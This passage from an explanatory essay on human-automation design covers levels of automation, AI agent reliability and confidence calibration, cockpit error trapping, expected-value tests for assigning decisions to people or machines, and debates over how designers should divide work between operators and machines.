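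Success on these tasks may not carry over to other work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remained weaker where the work needed judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own research work to argue that the tasks OpenAI's models complete with 80% success are far shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. His comparison illustrates the 2000 paper's warning about assumptions that fail in use, but it involves different kinds of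 task, so it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks each time. One model might always complete the same half of its tasks and always fail the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both have a 50% success rate, but people could learn which tasks to give the first model and would have to check all of the second model's work.

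Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running each task several times. They score a model's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on that task, and average the scores over all tasks. The predictable model above scores 1 and the other scores 0. They also measure how well a model copes with technical faults and reworded instructions, whether its confidence matches its results, and how serious its rule violations are.

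Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would have expected a much larger gain in reliability. Models that could complete a task often did not succeed on every attempt. Most coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. The study used only two sets of tasks and one software setup for each, so other setups might give different results.

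### Whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy

If a model's confidence showed which answers were likely to be wrong, people could check those and accept the rest. This requires both calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had improved in customer service but not on the general assistant tasks.

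ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Some questions were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90% confident scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence gives an average of 0.1875.

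Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (best) Brier scores, at 0.103, and one human volunteer scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of the newer models. The Brier score rewards both accuracy and calibration, so it doesn't measure either one separately. Even Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently less confident than it should have been.

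Models can do much worse on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance on each. Its estimates implied that it would settle about 54 of the 87 conjectures suitable for the main analysis, but it settled nine. Selection probably accounts for some of the gap, because choosing problems with high estimates tends to favor those whose estimates are too high.

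The estimates still helped to rank the problems. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the ratings to decide what to try first, but not as literal probabilities, because the model failed to settle about three-quarters of the conjectures it rated at 75% or higher.

Part of the problem may be how models report confidence. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), the internal activity of the models tested contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. The researchers brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy by adjusting that activity.

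Better confidence figures would help only if people used them. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people made yes-or-no judgements with an aid that also indicated how certain it was. The aid was sensitive enough to be right about 93% of the time if it favoured neither answer. People made so little use of the aid that they gained much less from it than pairs of people gain from working together.

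## How does the cost of a wrong decision limit what should be automated?

A machine that makes one wrong decision in a hundred may be good enough to sort holiday photographs but not to give anaesthetics, because a mistake with anaesthetics can do far more harm. Risk is the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. An error that costs $10 and happens once in 100 decisions carries a risk of 10 cents per decision. An error that costs $1 million and happens once in a million decisions carries a risk of $1 per decision, ten times as much, even though most users will never see it happen.

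### The four cases

In the 2000 paper, risk, the time available, and the person's intended role limit how far a designer should automate decisions.

The paper favours high automation where the risk is low. People who have lost track of what the system is doing may handle a failure badly, but the failure does little harm. Asking them to approve every minor decision could also leave them too busy for the important ones. Requiring the caretaker's consent for each change of temperature would make a heating system worse, even if the caretaker always chose correctly.

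High automation can also be right when an error would have very serious consequences but a person has no time to act. If instruments detect certain serious faults in a nuclear reactor, the control rods drop into the core and stop the reaction without any action by an operator. The paper gives two examples from aviation, a fighter aircraft that pulls itself up when it is about to hit the ground and the decision to reject a take-off when an engine fails. Before each take-off, the crew work out V1, the speed beyond which they may be unable to stop on the runway. An airliner near that speed can cover about 75 metres a second, so a pilot who takes two seconds to decide uses 150 metres of runway.

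Shutting down a reactor is nearly always safe, so a machine that does it unnecessarily mostly wastes money. During takeoff, both stopping and continuing can kill people. An aircraft that stops too late runs off the end of the runway, and one that continues with severe damage may be unable to fly. The lack of time is a reason to expect the pilot to make mistakes, but the designer still has to show that a machine would decide well.

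When the risk is high and a person would have time to respond, Parasuraman and his colleagues (2000) accept even full automation if nobody will ever have to step in. A driverless airport train can work this way because it can usually stop on the track and wait if something goes wrong. But a machine with no human backup has to cope with unforeseen faults as well as known ones, and they thought that most fault-management systems at the time could not.

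If the organisation does expect a person to take over in abnormal circumstances, the paper advises against highly automated decisions. It requires the designer to show that the design will not cause complacency or a loss of awareness or skill. AsisTIVA, the automated anaesthetic system, is one of these cases, and its trial did not show this because it measured only patient outcomes.

A company that keeps an engineer on call to rescue a system is relying on that engineer's skill and awareness. The designer still has to account for both, even if the manual calls the system fully automatic.

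### Error trapping

If a designer has good reason to let a machine choose the action even though a mistake would be serious, the paper recommends leaving a person some part in carrying the action out. For example, a machine might calculate an infusion rate but leave the anaesthetist to set the pump. This gives the anaesthetist a last chance to notice that the rate is wrong, which the paper calls error trapping.

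One of the paper's examples is the flight management system, the computer that holds an airliner's route. Air traffic controllers can send a new route as a digital message. Pilots can key it into the computer themselves or load it by pressing a button. Keying it in takes more work, but the paper argues that doing so may reveal errors that pilots missed when they first read the message.

The evidence for this is poor. In *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, Hahn and Hansman (1992) tested nine airline pilots in a simulator. During the descents, some clearances would have taken the pilots into thunderstorms, and others sent them to the wrong destination or the wrong starting point for their approach. The pilots keyed in each clearance in some runs, and it loaded automatically in others. The researchers also varied whether the clearance came by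 voice, as text or as a line on the map display, and whether the pilots had to read it back to the controller.

Pilots caught 64% of the routing errors when the route loaded automatically but only 42% when they keyed it in. They caught 96% of the clearances into thunderstorms, with no clear difference between the two methods.

The routing result is the opposite of what the 2000 paper would lead a designer to expect, but it comes from only 52 errors and was not statistically significant. The simulator's control unit also differed from the one the pilots used at work, which may have made keying harder. An earlier experiment with six pilots gave weak evidence that automation made them miss more errors, but it also changed how the clearances were presented, so its results could not separate the two effects.

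Hahn and Hansman expected pilots to catch more errors the more times they reviewed a clearance, but came to think that the type of review mattered more. A pilot keying in a route has to concentrate on entering it correctly, while one who doesn't have to key it in can consider whether it makes sense. Keying also took much longer. The display had a clearer effect than the method of entry. When the new route appeared on the same screen as the weather radar, pilots immediately rejected every clearance into a thunderstorm, compared with 52% of those sent as text and 56% of those given by voice.

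Manual entry also creates errors. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, calls incorrect data entry a common cause of departures from air traffic control instructions. He describes how the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg in 1992 tried to set a descent angle of about three degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, so their entry set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft crashed miles short of the runway. ALPA's *FAA En Route Domestic CPDLC*, a union guide for American airline pilots, recommends loading a route with a button as convenient and safer, because it removes typing errors.

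But a pilot can also consent to an action without noticing what is wrong with it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents in which the automation acted only with their consent. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the clearance was faulty or because the automation carried out a good clearance in the wrong way. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) gives an example of a faulty clearance, an instruction to "descend" to a height above the aircraft.

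The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They did worst when the automation did more than they expected. For example, some flight computers delete all the height restrictions on a route when the crew select a different runway, and Olson notes that pilots often don't check for this because they don't expect it. In a simulator study he cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page showing an error still missed it because the page was so cluttered.

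Having a human step before the action is therefore not enough to catch errors. The person has to check the machine's decision against something that could show it to be wrong, and have time to do so. A designer can encourage this by asking for the person's judgement before revealing the machine's. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searched breast X-rays with a program that marked suspicious areas. They missed fewer cancers when they searched the image before seeing the marks than when the marks appeared straight away, without raising more false alarms. However, this approach saves little work because people still have to search every image themselves.

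### The expected-value test

If either a person or a machine could do a job, a designer can compare the expected cost of their errors. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose this for detecting failures. In its simplest form, the calculation for each candidate is:

expected cost = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

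Here p is the probability that there is a failure to detect. The candidate with the lower expected cost should do the job. The full method can also include the benefits of correct decisions, which this version leaves out.

Suppose there is a failure in 1 case in 100. A person misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other cases. A machine has these rates reversed, missing 2% and raising a false alarm in 10%. Here are the results for 10,000 cases, with costs measured in false alarms:

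| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 198 | 990 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm | 698 | 1,090 |
| Total cost if it costs 99 times as much | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| Total cost if it costs 200 times as much | 2,198 | 1,390 |

The machine prevents eight misses but adds 792 false alarms, or 99 for each miss it prevents. It is the better choice only if a miss costs more than 99 times as much as a false alarm.

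That figure, like the credibility of an alarm, also depends on how common failures are. If 1 case in 10 were a failure, the machine would be better if a miss cost more than 9 times as much as a false alarm. At a ratio of 50, the machine would therefore be better than the person in one plant and worse than the same person in another, even if the plants differed only in how often failures occurred.

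The calculation is easiest when one organisation bears all the costs and can put a price on them. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) works through the example of a control room operator who receives an alert indicating that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Inspecting a container that is in fact empty costs 750 Israeli shekels, and starting to clean one that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels. But when the alert sounds, the chance that the container still holds milk is only about 0.003%, so the expected cost of cleaning without inspecting is well under one shekel. With these costs, inspecting would be worthwhile only if that chance were above about 13%.

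The operator should therefore obey the alert even when they suspect that it is false. Since their judgement should never change the action, the paper's measure of human responsibility is zero. A company that relied on this operator to catch false alerts would be paying for a check that provides no safeguard.

The test can assign some cases to the machine and others to a person. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), the machine compares the expected cost of deciding each case in a batch itself with that of referring it to a person. Every referral has a cost, and the person's decisions can get worse as the number of referrals grows.

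Suppose a miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 1, and the machine estimates a 1% chance of failure. Its expected cost is 1 if it does not sound the alarm and 0.99 if it does. The person from the earlier example would have an expected cost of about 0.12, so if a referral costs 0.2, referring the case would bring the total to about 0.32, much lower than either of the machine's options. But if the person is so busy that their expected cost rises to 0.9, the total for a referral is 1.1, and the machine should decide. This arrangement requires the machine's estimates to be accurate, at least near the point where it switches between deciding and referring.

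### Disputed and irreversible costs

The formula requires a cost for each kind of error, and people may disagree about those costs. Many American courts use a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A false positive treats someone who would have returned to court as a risk, a false negative releases someone who then fails to appear, and neither error has a market price.

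A study can test a range of ratios for how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and find where the preferred option changes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) does this with real court decisions. For failure to appear, the evidence favoured judges deciding alone over the risk score alone if wrongly restricting a defendant (a false positive) was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date (a false negative). Below that ratio, the evidence either favoured the score or was inconclusive. Someone who thinks the false positive is twice as bad therefore has reason to prefer judges alone, and an opponent would have to argue for a ratio below 1.63.

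The error rates were uncertain too. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can know whether that person would have returned to court, so the researchers had to use upper and lower bounds on the difference in error rates.

A single total also doesn't show who is harmed by each kind of error. A defendant may lose a job or a home because of a false positive, while a false negative takes up the court's time and may harm other people. The official who chooses the ratio may be affected by neither. If the machine in the table were used in a hospital, nurses would deal with most of its 792 extra false alarms, and patients would benefit from the eight prevented misses. Managers could make the choice visible by reporting the effects on each group separately, but they couldn't calculate how to weigh one group against the other.

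Averaging losses doesn't distinguish those that can be reversed from those that can't. Over a million decisions, losing $1 each time has the same expected cost as a one-in-a-million chance each time of losing $1 million. A company can budget for the small losses, but a single large one might bankrupt it, leaving no later decisions over which to spread the cost. Expected value can account for this if the designer assigns a high enough cost to ruin or death, but that figure is the hardest to agree on.

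Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One that is familiar in decision theory is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That doesn't help in the worked example, because the worst outcome for both the person and the machine is a missed failure. A limit on how often the worst outcome may happen is more useful. If a regulator allowed at most five missed failures in 10,000 cases, the machine would pass and the person would not, even at a cost ratio of 50, where the person has the better expected value. Choosing the limit still requires a value judgement, but people may find it easier to agree on a limit than on the price of a death.

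### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The consequences of a wrong decision are unusually unequal when a fighter aircraft may be about to hit the ground. An unnecessary pull-up usually takes a few seconds of the pilot's time, while a missed one usually destroys the aircraft and kills the pilot.

The US Air Force began fitting an automatic ground-collision avoidance system to its F-16 fighters in 2014. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out in a hard turn, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system at any time.

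By 2019, the system's developers credited it with saving eight pilots in seven incidents, and later counts are higher. In one 2016 incident, a student pilot lost consciousness and his aircraft went into a steep dive. The system pulled it out while his instructor called to him over the radio.

A count of rescues doesn't give the system's error rate, because it leaves out unnecessary pull-ups and crashes the system failed to prevent. In some incidents, the pilot might also have recovered in time without the system. But the rescue of an unconscious pilot is strong evidence for automating the pull-up, because a warning would have been useless.

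The design also avoids much of the harm to human performance that the primary criteria are meant to catch. The developers ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The order makes sense because pilots would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Until then the pilot is flying the aircraft, not supervising a machine that flies it, so the pilot still gets practice and has a reason to pay attention. For this reason, the success of a system that takes over for a few seconds is little evidence for one that flies for hours and relies on the pilot to take over from it.

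### Bounded and recoverable errors in AI tasks

Many AI systems can take on a wide variety of tasks, so their users often have to make the decisions about automation that a designer would once have made for them. Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, offer users a way to sort tasks according to what they know:

- Substitute tasks are ones that the user could not do even with expert help, but the AI can.
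- Complement tasks are ones that the user could do alone, and so can check.
- Aid tasks are ones that the user knows something about but needs the AI's help to finish.
- Non-negotiable tasks, such as personnel decisions and ethical reviews, need human judgement or accountability and stay with people.

The scheme is mainly meant to help people keep learning, but the user's knowledge also matters for safety, because someone who could do a task is better able to spot mistakes in it. Tsim and Gutoreva warn that people are prone to automation bias in substitute tasks. But apart from the non-negotiable group, the categories don't depend on how serious a mistake would be. Someone who can't program might ask an AI model to build a page showing a chess club's attendance or a hospital's stock of medicines. Both are substitute tasks, although an error in the second could leave a ward without a drug.

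Someone sorting tasks for automation by the 2000 paper's reasoning about risk would also check whether errors are bounded and recoverable. An error is bounded if the harm it can do has a known limit, and recoverable if someone can undo it before it does serious harm. A program that can spend no more than $50 makes bounded errors, even if no one can get the money back. A program that drafts emails makes recoverable errors as long as a person reads each draft before it goes out.

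Both properties depend on the surroundings as well as the task. An AI model that edits the only copy of a database could destroy it, but the same model working on a duplicate can do little damage until someone accepts its changes. Designers can therefore use duplicates, spending limits and delays before an action takes effect to move some tasks into the low-risk case, where high automation is easier to justify, without making the model more reliable.

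These protections have limits. A backup is useful only if someone notices the error before the system overwrites the last good copy, which again depends on people checking work that is usually right. Small errors can also add up, because a program can repeat a mistake much faster than a person can. Even with a limit of $50 per task, a program that makes the same mistake on 10,000 tasks can lose $500,000.

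## What should a designer do when the criteria conflict?

Parasuraman and colleagues applied their criteria to air traffic control, where automation can reduce controllers' workload but also make them less able to notice its mistakes. Two of them, Wickens and Parasuraman, had helped edit a US National Research Council report on automating air traffic control two years earlier.

### Air traffic control

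The recommendations differ by function, and so do the criteria behind them:

| Function | How far to automate | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering and analysing information | High, if the system proves reliable | Reliability |
| Choosing an action when the risk is low | High | Decision cost, which is small here |
| Choosing an action in all other situations | The computer suggests, and the controller decides | Complacency and loss of awareness and skill, together with decision cost |
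| Carrying out an action, if a machine has chosen it despite high risk | Moderate | Decision cost, since a human step may catch an error |

Suppose two aircraft will pass too close to each other in ten minutes. A computer can track both and predict the conflict, which saves the controller much mental arithmetic. There is little reason to think this would harm the controller's performance, so the designer's remaining concern is whether the predictions are right. The computer can also suggest that one aircraft climb. In crowded airspace, the climb might create a conflict with a third aircraft, and a controller who no longer chooses the solutions may not notice in time. The controller therefore has to accept the suggestion before the aircraft climbs.

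Low risk matters because a controller's slow recovery then does little harm. It therefore seems to allow levels of automation that the effects on the controller would have ruled out. That is sensible, but it means the designer has to consider the two sets of criteria together, which fits awkwardly with a procedure that applies them in order.

American controllers later received systems that mostly stayed within these limits. In the early 2000s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) installed the User Request Evaluation Tool in its en route centres. The tool predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and lets a controller test a change of route or height before giving the instruction, but the controller still decides. Engineers had been developing it since the 1990s, so its design doesn't show that anyone followed the 2000 paper. The reliability condition proved hard to meet. In 2012,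 researchers were still working out for the FAA whether conflict warnings were accurate enough to show the radar controller.

When two aircraft are less than a minute from colliding, an onboard collision-avoidance system signals the crew to climb or descend, and on some Airbus models the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre. The shortage of time justifies this automation, as it does for a reactor shutdown.

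Keeping the controller in charge of decisions limits traffic, because one person can follow only so many aircraft. From 2001, Heinz Erzberger and others at NASA proposed a ground system that would resolve conflicts and send instructions straight to the aircraft, so that the same airspace could hold much more traffic. It remained a research concept. Whether it would be worth building depends on how much extra traffic would justify a given loss of awareness, which designers can't determine from the 2000 model.

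### The missing weights

The model can't settle conflicts between criteria because, as Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged, it has no weights for either set of criteria. A designer doesn't need weights if one design is at least as good as the alternatives on every criterion, but otherwise someone has to decide which criteria matter more.

A designer can easily invent weights for the criteria, but the choice of design may then depend on those weights, and the scores don't show which weights are right. Suppose design X scores 8 out of 10 for workload and 4 for awareness, while design Y scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, X wins by 12 points to 11. If awareness counts double, Y wins by 17 to 16.

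Machines that recommend actions also have weights for different outcomes built into them. A program that recommends treatment when the diagnosis is uncertain depends on an assumption about how bad an unnecessary operation is compared with an untreated disease. A doctor can accept the program's probabilities and still reject its advice, because the doctor or the patient values those outcomes differently. This makes the program's reliability harder to measure than that of a program that only diagnoses, since there may be no single right answer to check it against.

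A better approach, where it is possible, is to convert the effects on people into something that already matters, such as the number of errors that do harm. Poor awareness, complacency and lost skill all make an operator less likely to recover from the machine's errors. If e is the machine's error rate and r is the share of errors that the operator recovers before they do harm, then:

rate of harmful errors = e × (1 − r)

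Here are two invented designs for the same job, each handling 10,000 cases:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Errors | 200 | 100 |
| Share the operator recovers | 80% | 50% |
| Errors recovered | 160 | 50 |
| Errors that do harm | 40 | 50 |
| Rate of harmful errors | 0.4% | 0.5% |

B makes half as many errors as A but does more harm, because its operator is worse at recovering from them. To do no more harm than A, B would need an operator who recovers from 60% of its errors. Comparing only the machines would lead a buyer to choose B, while comparing only the operators would greatly overstate A's advantage.

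B could still be the better choice if it saves enough work. It causes ten more harmful errors in 10,000 cases, which adds 0.1% of the cost of one such error to the expected cost of each case. If a harmful error costs $2,000, that adds $2 per case, so B is worth having if it saves more than two minutes of an operator's time at $60 an hour. If a harmful error costs $2 million, B would have to save more than 33 hours per case.

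This is the expected-value test with the operator's recovery included, but so far it assumes that recovery costs nothing. In practice, recovering from an error may mean stopping a production line or repeating an examination. A needs 110 more recoveries than B, so if each recovery costs more than one-eleventh as much as a harmful error, B is cheaper even before counting the work it saves.

The recovery rate can also change after the designer measures it. If B's operators lose practice and their recovery rate falls from 50% to 30% over five years, B will cause 70 harmful errors in 10,000 cases instead of 50. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, describes a similar problem in driving. Early automation handles the simple, frequent hazards and leaves drivers to handle harder ones with little warning. If drivers lose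 the skill for those harder hazards faster than engineers can automate them, each improvement in the car could create a period when neither the driver nor the car handles them well.

A designer can instead try to raise the recovery rate without giving up any automation. A display that shows what the process is doing may help operators notice an error, and so may training in which they see the machine fail. If either raised B's recovery rate above 60%, B would do less harm than A and also leave the operator less work. Trying to improve the design with the better machine is often more important than choosing between two finished designs.

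### Predicting how well people will recover

All this requires a figure for r, which is hard to get. To distinguish a recovery rate of 50% from one of 60%, researchers would need to surprise about 100 operators once each, and even then the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. Designers also want the figure before they have built anything to test.

NASA has funded three software tools that predict how automation will affect the people who use it, and Wickens worked on all of them. They share a model of whether a person will notice an unexpected change on a display. People are more likely to notice a change that stands out and appears near where they are looking, and less likely to notice it when they are busy or don't expect it. Operators of a highly reliable machine are less likely to notice when it fails because they don't expect it to.

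The Automation Design Advisor Tool evaluates designs for flight management computers. A designer reproduces the layout of the displays and controls and describes how pilots will use them. The tool then rates six aspects of the design, such as how noticeable a change of mode is and how easily pilots might confuse two terms, and marks possible problems with traffic-light colours. In a validation test, five people used the tool to rate three designs. A commercial system with known faults came last, a newer one came second, and one that human factors specialists had designed to fix such faults came first.

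The developers expected that order, but with only three designs, the tool had a one-in-six chance of producing it by luck. The exercise also did not involve any pilots recovering from a failure. It shows that the tool can reproduce expert opinion, which is useful to a designer with no experts to ask.

Another tool, MIDAS-FAST, predicts how people will supervise a robotic arm like the one on the International Space Station. Its developers compared the predictions with the performance of 36 highly trained people who moved a simulated arm by hand, with a display of the recommended path, or with an autopilot. More automation improved routine work and reduced workload, but made people worse at detecting and handling failures. The model's predictions for failures correlated with the results at .97.

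This near-perfect correlation comes from only three conditions. A guess that performance would worsen in equal steps from manual work to the autopilot would have scored at least .87, as long as the order was right. The validation therefore supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence about its size.

S-PRINT, designed for long space missions, comes closest to what is needed in the example of A and B. It combines the degree of automation, the machine's reliability, how noticeable the failure is, and whether the machine gives wrong advice or none at all. In the developers' validation, people worked with the robotic arm while looking after a simulated life-support system like the one Manzey and colleagues used. An aid helped them diagnose and repair faults until, at the end, it unexpectedly gave no advice. Across four conditions (with and without the aid, under higher and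 lower workload), predicted and actual times correlated at .99 for detecting a fault and .88 for repairing it.

With four conditions, a correlation of .88 or stronger would arise by chance about 12% of the time, and one of .99 or stronger about 1% of the time, so the detection result is fairly convincing and the repair result is suggestive. But a correlation can be perfect even if every predicted time is half the real one. A designer who needs to know whether operators will recover within 60 seconds needs accurate predicted times and an estimate of how much recovery times vary from person to person.

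The developers consider full validation of such models virtually impossible, because the models predict more measures than any one experiment can check. For now, designers can use the models to find weak points and to decide which designs to test on people. A choice as close as the one between A and B would need testing with people.

### A rule that allows no trade

A public authority can avoid the weighting problem by forbidding designers to trade human performance for anything else. The 2003 edition of the FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard* comes close to this by allowing designers to automate a function only if doing so improves system performance "without reducing human involvement, situation awareness, or human performance" in the task.

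The FAA's rule is much stricter than the 2000 model, which lets designers accept some loss. Taken literally, the rule would allow very little automation, since nearly all automation, including an autopilot, reduces human involvement in something. The more automated conflict tool in the 2002 simulation would also fail, because it lowered controllers' awareness.

Another requirement in the same standard is easier to apply. A system must not depend so heavily on automation, or on skills that automation has weakened, that people can no longer recover safely from an emergency or run the system by hand if the automation fails. According to the accompanying discussion, designers should balance efficiency with the ability to recover. The requirement sets a minimum for recovery and lets designers make trade-offs above it. In the example, if the minimum were 60%, B would fail whatever it saved, and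 if it were 50%, the designer could compare the costs. The standard doesn't give a number for the minimum, so someone still has to choose it.

The standard also turns the concern for human performance into tests that an engineer can schedule. It requires developers to test automation both when it works and when it fails, and to try it with representative users in a realistic setting before introducing it, to make sure that it doesn't impair the users' performance or add to their workload. The AsisTIVA trial would not have met a requirement like this, because it didn't test the anaesthetists. Done properly, the FAA's two tests would supply the recovery rates needed for the arithmetic.

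The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that adaptive automation, in which the division of work between people and machines changes with the circumstances, generally improved performance. It also reports that limited research found benefits for noticing and recovering from failures. But it found relatively few guidelines to help designers decide who should do what in the first place.

### The dispute over whether levels help designers

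In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to this shortage of guidance, with a lead article by Kaber. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms he discussed: that designers should not use some levels at all, that a level doesn't show who is responsible for the outcome, and that levels address the wrong design question.

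Kaber nevertheless wanted to repair the approach. He proposed that each level come with a detailed account of how it affects people's performance, workload and awareness, in normal operation and when something goes wrong. If these accounts were accurate, they would help designers a great deal. A car designer, for example, could look up how conditional automation, in which the car drives but the driver must be ready to take over, is likely to affect the driver.

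Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone will ever be able to fill in the table. They cite a 1985 review of methods for dividing work, which found that the necessary data did not exist and probably never would. They also note that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis on the routine–failure trade-off used anyone other than students. More automation helped routine work in one of those four, harmed it in another and made no detectable difference in the other two. Only one of the four measured the return to manual work, and it found no significant difference. Four experiments are too few to justify relying on the predictions in a power plant, or to show that levels never predict professional performance. Their own experiment with nuclear crews added to Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts.

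They also cite practitioners who gave up on levels. Several airlines at first had a policy of ranking cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy, but dropped it after some experience. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer separately or together, and the possible combinations don't form a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had spent several meetings on levels asked whether anyone there found them useful, and nobody said yes.

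The drilling story rests on a single show of hands. The airlines' experience is better evidence against a single scale, but the 2000 model already rates each stage separately, and a designer could do the same for each device. The drawback, as Jamieson and Skraaning note, is that with enough separate ratings every system becomes a special case, and general predictions about "more automation" no longer apply.

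Some design questions aren't about how much to automate. While developing ideas for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it. They found nothing in the research on levels of automation to help them.

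In the special issue, Matthew Johnson and colleagues offered a different method, which they call coactive design. The designer breaks the job into small tasks and lists what each one requires. For each requirement, the designer records whether the person and the machine can each meet it alone, meet it but not reliably, meet it only with help, or not meet it at all, and then whether the other could help. The result is a list of what each must be able to see, predict and control in the other.

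When a line is blocked in an automated anaesthetic, the pump might detect most blockages but miss slow ones, while an anaesthetist could spot a slow one from a gradual rise in pressure. The analysis would therefore require the pump to display recent pressure readings, a requirement that choosing between level 5 and level 6 would not produce. Johnson's group used the method to design a robot and its controls for a US government robotics contest, and their team came second in the 2015 final. That shows the method can work in demanding conditions, but without a comparison nobody can tell how much it contributed to the result. The method also assigns no weights, so if displaying the pressure adds to the anaesthetist's workload, the designer still has to decide whether the display is worth it.

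The defenders conceded part of the criticism. According to Kaber, Wickens suggested a more elaborate version of degree of automation to account for sudden jumps in how people respond as automation increases. This would make the model fit the evidence better, but a designer would have to know where the jumps are before using it.

Endsley's answer was to treat the level of automation as one design choice among several. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), she had set out a model of how people oversee automated systems, combining research on awareness, monitoring and trust with ways to improve each. The presentation *Situation awareness and the future of automation* lists other choices, including which functions to automate and when. On this view, if operators recover badly at level 6, a better display might help more than moving to level 5.

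Sheridan, who drew up the original ten levels with Verplank, gives a simpler defence in his book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, where he notes that they never intended the scale as guidance for design. Canellas and Haga (2020), who criticise the use of levels for automated cars, quote him as writing in 2018 that it was never "a prescription for designing automation". This is a fair defence of the 1978 scale, but it doesn't cover the 2000 model, which Sheridan also helped to write and which does tell designers how to choose a level. By 2018 he doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science, and expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

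Kaber's 2019 review suggests using the rival methods at different times. Designers would start with levels of automation to list the possible ways of dividing the work, and use the degree of automation to consider what happens in a failure. They would turn to coactive design when working out the details and keep using it with prototypes. After the system entered service, records of how people used it would improve the predictions for the next one. This schedule is plausible because a list of options is most useful before anyone has chosen one, and a detailed analysis needs a design to analyse. But it comes from a review of proposals, some still under development, and few projects would have the resources to use them all.

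Designers continue to develop both approaches. *Beyond Levels of Automation* offers questions drawn from building software for planning military airlifts, with examples of how the answers shaped the designs. *Designing by Degree* extends an eight-level scale from NASA and combines it with reusable patterns for teamwork between people and machines. Its purpose is partly to give engineers, commanders and policymakers a common language, and a scale can provide one even if it is of little use for predicting how an operator will cope with a failure.

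## What does AI assistance do to the people who decide with it?

Most of the evidence on workload, awareness, monitoring and skill comes from cockpits, control rooms and laboratories. Researchers have begun to look for the same effects in people who use AI at work. The best data come from medicine and software, where hospitals and companies already keep records of what people find and approve. Many warnings about AI are still predictions based on the older research, and the new measurements only partly support them.

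### Skill: colonoscopy with the AI switched off

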